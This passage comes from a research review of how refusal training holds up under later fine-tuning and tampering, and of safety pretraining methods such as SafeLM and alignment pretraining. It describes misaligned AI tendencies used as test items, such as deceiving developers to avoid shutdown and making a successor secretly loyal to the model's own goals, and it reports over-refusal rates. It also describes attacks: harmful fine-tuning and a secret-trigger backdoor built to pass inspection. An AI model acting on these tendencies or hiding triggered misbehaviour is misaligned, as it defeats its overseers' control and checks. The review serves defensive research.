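Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors. They generated answers to 1,000 requests with a Safe RLHF model and had experts check them. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted 94 answers, of which 86 were safe. The cost model built by Pandit and colleagues accepted 786, of which 714 were safe. Safe RLHF's cost model therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers. It seemed to react to alarming words. For example, it classified a reply as unsafe because it told a novelist that a character would need a lockpick or a locksmith to open a lock.

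They blame this partly on the comparisons. Five answers to one request give five safe or harmful marks but ten comparisons, and each comparison pushes one answer's cost up, even if both answers are safe. Their replacement learns only from the marks. The test used their own data and labelling rules, which may partly explain why Safe RLHF's cost model did so much worse than in its original tests. But the model also did badly on XSTest, an outside benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them.

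A cost model that flags safe answers as harmful makes a chatbot less helpful, but one that misses harmful answers is more dangerous, because training rewards any helpful answer it mistakes for a safe one. Counting harmful answers with the same cost model won't reveal these misses. Pandit and colleagues report that their chatbot gave 14 unsafe answers to 120 attacks, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF, but they identified unsafe answers with the cost model that had guided their chatbot's training. Their comparisons by human judges are better evidence and show a smaller advantage.

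HC-RLHF's statistical guarantee doesn't cover these errors either. Testing more answers gives a more precise average of the cost model's scores, but doesn't make the scores themselves more accurate. The guarantee also depends on users' requests resembling the test requests, and attackers have good reason to send different ones. HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA all use the same collection of human judgements about harm, *BeaverTails* (2023), so they may all miss the harms it misses.

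HC-RLHF and LARA also train their cost models on comparisons alone, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mark the boundary between safe and harmful. LARA's limit was −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model because the two started with different average costs. An auditor who sees only the limit can't tell how much harm it allows. To find out, the auditor would need people to judge a sample of the finished chatbot's answers.

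### No test of later fine-tuning

None of these papers reports whether the limit's effect lasts if the model is later fine-tuned without it. Safe RLHF fine-tuned its model three times, but with a limit each time. If a developer continued training for helpfulness alone, the training would no longer penalise harmful answers, and the chatbot might lose some of its caution. LARA's selection step would still work after fine-tuning because it is separate from the weights, but the developer would have to recalculate λ for the new mix of answers.

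## Refusal training and what later fine-tuning does to it

Ordinary refusal training is the standard safeguard in released chatbots, and researchers have often tested how later fine-tuning affects it. Models can stop refusing harmful requests after very little further training, even on harmless data, and most methods for preventing this have failed in independent tests.

### How a model learns to refuse

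Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. They then usually apply RLHF or DPO, which make the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. The model keeps any harmful knowledge from pretraining and learns only to withhold it.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability that it gives a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

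P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but if it did start one, it would be as likely to finish it as before.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that released models take this shortcut. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its predictions differed greatly from its base model's for the first few tokens and much less after that. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but this fell to 2% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had evidently learned in pretraining how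 such a sentence continues, so refusal training could achieve a lot just by teaching it to start one.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both encourage models to rely on refusing at the start of an answer. The example answers that people write for fine-tuning don't begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model writes itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice in recovering from a bad start. When an answer had continued some way past its opening without a refusal, the chat models tested went on to give harmful content more than half the time.

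Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When an answer had started harmfully, the share of harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. On a standard test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including well into the answer. But the refusals that Qi, Panda and colleagues trained still failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful examples.

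### Harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals too

Businesses often fine-tune a chatbot for their own purposes, such as tutoring, and may assume that it will still refuse harmful requests afterwards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning chatbots for one pass through popular training sets that contain no deliberately harmful material. GPT-4 graded the answers to 330 harmful requests, and the table gives the share with the worst possible grade.

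| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals in every case, so a business that checked only for violent content could miss most of the damage.

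Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data weakens refusal much faster. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six weight updates. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of a response, where refusal training also had most of its effect.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour because developers use so little safety data compared with pretraining data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token the model expects with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training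 it to compress the text into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the total number of bits depends mostly on the largest collection of text, which is the pretraining data.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data, and D₃ a small new collection. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older collections less well. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which its compression of D₁ and D₂ gets worse, then, up to a constant factor,

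r₂ ≈ k · r₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the safety data, later fine-tuning makes the model lose its fit to the safety data roughly a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the argument from whole datasets to single training examples.

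The proof needs strong assumptions. It treats the model as having learned all three collections together, each weighted by its size. In practice, developers train on one after another, and the latest data can have far more influence than its size suggests. The proof also assumes that the collections are independent, although the base model's response to "I apologize, but I cannot" suggests that pretraining text already contains many refusals. Ji and colleagues see the main theoretical weakness in a third assumption, that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and many are rare.

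Their experiments give the argument some support. They saved copies of models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each copy on answers from the others. In all 27 comparisons, it was easier to train a copy back to an earlier copy's answers than forward to a later copy's, though some differences were tiny. The results show a pull towards earlier behaviour, but they don't show that the volume of pretraining data causes it.

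In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe, an effect they call rebound. Safety initially fell more steeply in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory suggests.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they varied the amount of safety data. They taught a Llama 2 base model to follow instructions, added different numbers of safety examples, and then fine-tuned it again. The table shows the model's harmfulness scores, where lower is safer.

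| Further fine-tuning | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | About 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 22% | 7% | 3% |
| Alpaca | 55% | 56% | 41% | 32% |
| Summaries of conversations | 56% | 49% | 37% | 30% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75% | 76% | 67% | 64% |

The models with more safety examples were still safer at the end, which is the opposite of rebound. The results do support the idea that a small amount of safety training doesn't last, since fine-tuning on Alpaca removed all the benefit of 1,000 examples. Among safety sets of equal size, those that resembled the later fine-tuning data gave less durable protection, by up to about 10 percentage points.

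*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer turns that detection into a refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it near the output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that a model's internal signal of harm can become clearer as a harmful answer continues, even when its behaviour doesn't show it.

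Guo and colleagues could restore refusals with a few safety examples. This suggests that refusal depends on a weak link between recognising harm and choosing the first words of the answer, which a little training can break or repair. The result is harder to explain if models lose refusals because of the volume of pretraining data. Ji and colleagues may still be right that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, but the size of the safety data alone doesn't explain how fast this happens.

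### Testing 21 models against nine kinds of modification

*TamperBench* is the broadest test of how well refusals survive deliberate modification. It covers 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Sixteen are ordinary base or post-trained models. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers hardened, one of them by circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content.

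The researchers applied nine kinds of modification to each model. Two used harmless fine-tuning data to imitate accidental damage, six used harmful data, and one changed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and modification, a search program tried 40 settings, and the researchers reported the one that produced the most harmful answers.

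They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which another language model checks whether an answer is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and convincing it is. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on the quality of the answers as well as how often the model complies, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model complied with 74% of requests.

The researchers counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 50%, for example, had to score at least 45%. Without this rule, the search could pick a model that agrees to every request but can no longer help. When the researchers dropped the rule, one modification of Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

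Even with the rule, the worst-case harmfulness of every model exceeded 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller models often scored lower, but mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing, not because they refused more often. Larger models did not appear safer. In preliminary tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93.

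Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) that people could use capable models without guardrails to do harm on a scale no single person could manage by hand. *TamperBench* is strong evidence that the guardrails can be removed. It is weaker evidence of how much harm would follow, because most of the models are small and the score measures how useful an answer looks, not whether it would work.

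### Post-trained models against base models

Post-training teaches a model both to refuse and to follow instructions well, so it could make a modified model either safer or more dangerous. *TamperBench* found some evidence of both effects.

Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after modification than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter models, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across the malicious modifications for the post-trained version and 0.84 for the base version, although their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. The post-trained model refused slightly more often, and its harmful answers were less specific.

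In the Llama family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful. After modification, both 8-billion-parameter versions refused about 10% of the time, but the post-trained version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The gap was larger at 1 billion parameters, where the post-trained model also refused less often. Llama's instruction-following training seems to have survived better than its refusal training. Because the families differ in many ways besides refusal training, these comparisons don't show what caused the opposite results.

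### Why hardening looked stronger in its inventors' tests

The five hardened models did little better than the rest. The most resistant was trained with a method called TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the safeguard can withstand it later. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and after malicious modification it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. But even before modification it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24%. The 10% rule compares each model with its own starting point, so it doesn't count ability already lost to hardening.

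*TamperBench* also applied each of seven hardening methods to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of modifications. Some methods helped against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Under this attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after tuning. Under the full-strength attack, every defence in this comparison, tuned or not, still ended with a score of 0.82 or more.

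The inventors' results had looked much better. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to prove robust under the paper's rigorous tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated such claims by rerunning the tests of TAR and another method, RepNoise. They tested a version of TAR meant to remove knowledge about biological weapons, but the problems they found also apply to tests of hardened refusals.

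One problem was that the original results depended partly on chance. The original RepNoise test presented the fine-tuning data in the same order every time. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the test five times, the hardened model became almost as harmful as the ordinary one in some runs. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. Originally, two of these attacks had left the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology near 25%, the level of guessing, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the worst of the five repetitions, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to its level before hardening.

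The original tests also covered too few ways of fine-tuning. Attacks tended to work better with widely used training software than with the inventors' own code, and small changes in the settings could defeat the safeguard. TAR's main results were averages over 28 "adversaries", 20 of which used the same basic method and data with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result is more informative than the average. The wording of the test also affected the results. An early TAR model's biology score rose from near 25% to above 45% when the questions came in the model's normal chat format.

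According to *TamperBench*, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like the rating that certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which shows more fully how a safeguard breaks down.

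### What refusal training costs

Refusal training can weaken a model's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had become less safe after being trained to reason step by step. Training them on short, direct refusals made them safer again but reduced the reasoning accuracy of two of them by about 15 percentage points. Training on SafeChain, a set of safety examples, harmed reasoning less but also restored less safety.

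*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this cost by comparing a model's reasoning score before and after safety training:

Δ = J(after) − J(before)

If Δ is negative, its size is the "safety tax". If it is zero or positive, there is no tax.

The safety tax, the reasoning ability a model loses in safety training, depends on how the training examples are written. People or other models usually write them, often in a style unlike the model's own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites them to match the model's style. Compared with training on the originals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one safety dataset and 21.2% for another, while keeping the models about as safe. Reasoning also suffered more when the examples were further from the model's usual style. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from this mismatch in style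 rather than from learning to refuse.

Over-refusal is another drawback, and hardening can make it worse. *TamperBench* found that a Llama model hardened with T-Vaccine refused ordinary test questions and often answered the others wrongly, which left its MMLU-Pro score at about 7%. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that a later version of TAR no longer revealed hazardous knowledge when the question format changed, but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Such a model may look safer when tested on dangerous questions but be much less useful to a biology student.

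### Where refusals still help

Most of these failures require access to a model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. A company that keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning can keep its model's refusals in place, although users may still get around some of them with adversarial prompts. If it does offer fine-tuning, it can control how the training works.

The company can mix examples of refusals into each customer's data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples reduced the share from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, and the original model's share was 5.5%. Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples 3% of the data, which lowered their best-protected model's harmfulness score from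 30% to 3% after fine-tuning on conversation summaries, but only from 32% to 22% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Qi, Panda and colleagues instead build a constraint into the later fine-tuning itself. They multiply the update for each token by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_old is the probability that the original chatbot gave the token and p_new its current probability. At the start the two are equal and w is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, w shrinks. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so that w drops to about 0.02 once a token is ten times as likely as before. For later tokens they set it to 0.1, which leaves w at about 0.89. This protects the opening of the answer, where most of the refusal training sits, and lets the rest adapt.

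After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. After training on conversation summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the constraint barely reduced the quality of the summaries. It lowered accuracy on school mathematics more noticeably, from 41.7% to 37.4%, although a second model, Gemma, lost no accuracy.

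A company can also test each customised model before releasing it, but a dishonest customer may be able to hide the damage. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret trigger. On harmful requests, 63.3% of the model's answers got the worst grade when the trigger was present, but only 4.2% did without it, a rate that could easily pass an inspection.

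Developers who publish their weights can only recommend these precautions.

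## Putting safety into the pretraining text

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answers, so a little further training can undo it. Some researchers therefore work safety into the pretraining text. In small models, refusals then hold up much better through harmless fine-tuning, and the text can also influence the actions a model takes. The protection is far weaker against deliberate attempts to remove it.

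### Rewriting the web for SafeLM

The best-studied example is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that Maini, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They started with educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text, the same sources used to train the ordinary model SmolLM2.

The researchers first scored the web text for risk, from 0 (safe) to 5. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample, then used those scores to train and choose cheaper classifiers for the rest. Two classifiers scored each text and the higher score counted, so the process was more likely to flag harmless text than to miss harmful text. Some candidate classifiers flagged too much harmless text to be usable. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation because the article jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at you.

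Text with a score of 0 stayed as it was. Another language model rewrote text with a score of 1 to 3 and added context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is a painful part of history. The model was instructed to use 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and it produced about 100 billion tokens.

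The researchers turned text with a score of 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They varied the speakers' names and occupations. They also had a model turn these conversations into articles that teach the same moral lesson.

Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, at about 5% of positions. A model that learns to predict the tag also learns to recognise the kind of text around it. While the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the riskier half. SafeBeam works only as long as whoever runs the model leaves it on.

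### What each kind of text contributed

Maini and colleagues pretrained several models on different mixtures, gave them all ordinary post-training with safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Before the mathematics, attacks on all the models they compared had a success rate near zero. The differences appeared afterwards:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after fine-tuning | Average score on nine ability tests |
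|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning tags | 8.4% | – |

Removing the unsafe text without replacing it made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each row of the table adds an ingredient to those above it, so the table doesn't show what any ingredient would achieve alone. Moral lessons might have added less if they had come before the refusals.

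The researchers also tested introducing the warning tags late. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against a model that saw the tags only in post-training, compared with about 8% against one that saw them throughout pretraining. The second model also saw far more tagged text, so the difference could reflect quantity as well as timing.

The model's abilities hardly changed on average. Its score on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but it had little mathematical ability to begin with.

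### SafeLM against SmolLM2

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture. Both models received the same safety post-training and then one round of fine-tuning on school mathematics. The attack success rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and the ability scores were measured before the mathematics fine-tuning.

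| | SafeLM | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before fine-tuning | 0.16% | 2.58% |
| Attack success rate after fine-tuning | 0.80% | 14.16% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 26.56% | 49.55% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 21.13% | 45.78% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.31% | 31.77% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 56.67% | 64.88% |
| Average ability | 27.42% | 48.00% |

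SafeLM continued to refuse unsafe requests, but it scored barely above chance on general knowledge (where chance is 25%) and common sense (20%). These scores don't establish that safety training reduced its ability by 20 points.

However, SmolLM2 had much more pretraining than SafeLM-1.7B. The download page for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B* gives a budget of 600 billion tokens, while SmolLM2 trained on about 11 trillion (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025, *SmolLM2*), about 18 times as many. SmolLM2's developers also adjusted the mixture of text during training and saved much of the best mathematics and code for the end.

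The model that Maini and colleagues trained on unmodified text is a fairer comparison for SafeLM. It scored 27.4% on general knowledge, 18.8% on common sense and 7.0% on school mathematics, so it was about as weak as SafeLM even though it was trained without safety text. Most of the 20-point gap therefore probably comes from SmolLM2's longer and richer training.

The unequal budgets also complicate the safety comparison. Ji and colleagues found that models with more pretraining lost safety more steeply at first, so SmolLM2 might have lost more than SafeLM even if both had been trained on the same kind of text. But the unmodified-text model also lost much more safety than SafeLM, which suggests that the safety text made a difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The two papers used the same four sets of harmful requests and the same mathematics problems, yet SafeLM's attack success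 rate after fine-tuning was under 1% in one and between 8% and 20% in the other, depending on whether the model had the warning tags.

SafeLM also refuses too many harmless prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that it refused 33.2% of them, about twice as many as the paper's own models. With different post-training the figure fell to 17.3%, but attacks then succeeded more often. Maini and colleagues, who gave all their models the same post-training, found that safety text in pretraining did not increase refusals of 300 harmless requests. SafeLM's extra refusals may therefore come more from its post-training than from its pretraining.

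### Passing the safety on to an ordinary model

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for safety. The computation cost about $250,000 even for a model as small as SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining.

They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. The student, SmolLM2, writes its own answer to a prompt taken from SafeLM's safety text. At each token, the method compares the student's probabilities p with the probabilities q that SafeLM would have given at the same point:

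D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum D runs over the student's 16 most likely tokens v, and training lowers it. If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.36. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, D falls to about 0.04.

Imitating SafeLM in everything would also pass on its weaknesses, so the training objective has a second part that rewards good answers to ordinary instructions:

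0.7 × (distance from the teacher) + 0.3 × (error on ordinary instructions)

In a test with a larger student model, dropping the second part lowered the model's ability by almost 4 points and made its safety less durable.

| Model | Attack success rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
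| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from a teacher with ordinary pretraining | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |

Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of the best student by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 for ordinary post-training and 0.64 for SafeLM. Distillation closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary post-training and SafeLM with no loss of ability. The last two rows show that distillation needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and the student's own answers. A student trained only on SafeLM's answers gets no correction for the mistakes it would make itself.

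This method corrects a model after training, but it uses a teacher model that had safety built in during pretraining. It weakens the claim that safety must be built into a model from the start to last, although the teacher still has to be pretrained that way.

The method also worked on larger models from another family, where it first has to match up tokens because the two models split text differently. After fine-tuning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 11.57%, compared with 18.74% for ordinary post-training. For one with 8 billion parameters, the rates were 11.86% and 16.66%. For a model that answers questions about images, the rate after fine-tuning on science questions was 8.82% instead of 33.26%.

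The advantage over ordinary post-training disappeared when 20% or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. SafeLM was more resistant in this test, but attacks on it still succeeded 40.8% of the time when 40% of the data was harmful.

### When to start

SafeLM's training included safety text from the first step. Sam and colleagues tested whether that is the best time to introduce it, using the same rewritten text, refusals and warning tags. They pretrained four models of SafeLM's size on 600 billion tokens each. For three of them, they introduced the safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and used only text that the classifiers had labeled safe until that point. They trained the fourth only on text labeled safe.

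With ordinary decoding, starting the safety measures 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining produced the safest models, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% was best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe right after pretraining, consistent with the SafeLM results.

SafeBeam worked best with a start at 0% in all three of these tests. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the link between the warning tag and harmful text, and an early start gives the model more practice at it. Sam and colleagues also found that the internal signals of models with an early start separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly. But against adversarial text tailored to each model, SafeBeam worked much better with a start at 20% or 60%. They suggest an untested explanation for the advantage of a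 delay, which is that a model may first need a stable grasp of language, and earlier safety lessons may turn into shallow rules of thumb.

The results don't support the worry that early safety material damages a model's abilities. Average scores were 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6% when the material was introduced 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining, and 36.1% when the model was trained only on safe text. More than half of the drop between 0% and 60% came from a trivia test, where accuracy fell from 12.7% to 5.8%. Rewritten pages may preserve facts that are missing from training on safe text alone.

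An earlier start also means more safety text in total, so the experiment varies both timing and amount. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. But none of their models began with unfiltered web text, so the experiment doesn't show how well safety text works on a model already trained on the harmful pages.

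### Stories about how AIs behave

A model can refuse every harmful request and still have bad tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive its developers to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models pick up such tendencies from what people write about AI. The web contains a lot of science fiction about rogue machines and research on how AI could go wrong. A model that has to predict what an AI assistant would do might draw on this text and behave as it describes.

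The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the data. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

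The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor has to choose between making it faithful to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents for each question in the first group below and none for the second. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

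| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for good behaviour. Extra stories of bad behaviour moved its score to about 50% on the first group and had no effect on the second. Good examples had a much larger effect, which was just as clear on the second group, so the model had not simply memorised what to do in each situation.

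All four models then had the same post-training. When the researchers also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first group, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has seen plenty of it.

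Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training reportedly achieved most of the benefit, so the method can be used on an existing base model. Ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests. But the safety questions only test whether the model chooses the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task where nobody spells out the options.

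### A persona from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reaches a different conclusion about timing. Its models are trained on ordinary documents, about 10% of which are interrupted by an AI-written comment. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, in light of a written constitution. Half of the annotated text is harmful and half is harmless, so that the assistant doesn't appear only alongside harmful text. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

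The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments from the start and others only in the final stage of pretraining. Both versions used exactly the same tokens, which makes this a better controlled test of timing than the one by Sam and colleagues.

Early comments worked better than late ones for instilling values. On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, such as whether to report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, models with early comments chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than models with late comments. The difference was only about 4 points in smaller models with a fifth as much training. Late comments were no better than none on these dilemmas, but they worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into harmful answers).

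Late training was enough for Tice and colleagues but not here, possibly because their documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices much like those in the test. The comments only reflect on whatever the page is about, and a model may need longer to turn them into general values.

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of teaching material about chemistry. Every model's values got worse, but the models with early comments still had better values than the others. All the models also became much less resistant to harmful requests, with attack success rates rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, the rate returned to about 2% and the values largely recovered. So even a model with safety text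 in its pretraining needs safety examples during later training, which a developer who controls that training can easily add. Changes that need no training also removed the jailbreak resistance from every version, but they affected the values less.

The values showed up in the dilemmas only if the post-training answers had the same reflective style as the comments. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the advantage disappeared. In another experiment, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model with ordinary pretraining then never cited that article, but the model with early comments still cited it about a fifth as often as before, on average, so it must have learned the article in pretraining.

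All the value scores come from the probabilities that the models assigned to fixed answers, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The scores show a preference, but nobody has yet tested whether it would hold in a model that acts on its own.

### Harmful answers from harmless text

A model trained on nothing harmful may still work out harmful answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Safe Data* by training a tiny model on an invented medical world in which they control every fact. Asking which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful, but asking what a drug does is harmless, even if the answer is heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects.

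In one experiment, the pretraining data excluded all text that went from a bad outcome to the drug that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks on the model still succeeded 43.2% of the time, because it could reverse the facts it had learned about side effects. When the harmful text was rewritten as warnings instead, the rate was 62.0%. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The rule that one question is harmful and its reverse is harmless is artificial, but real knowledge of medicine or chemistry can also answer both harmful and harmless questions.

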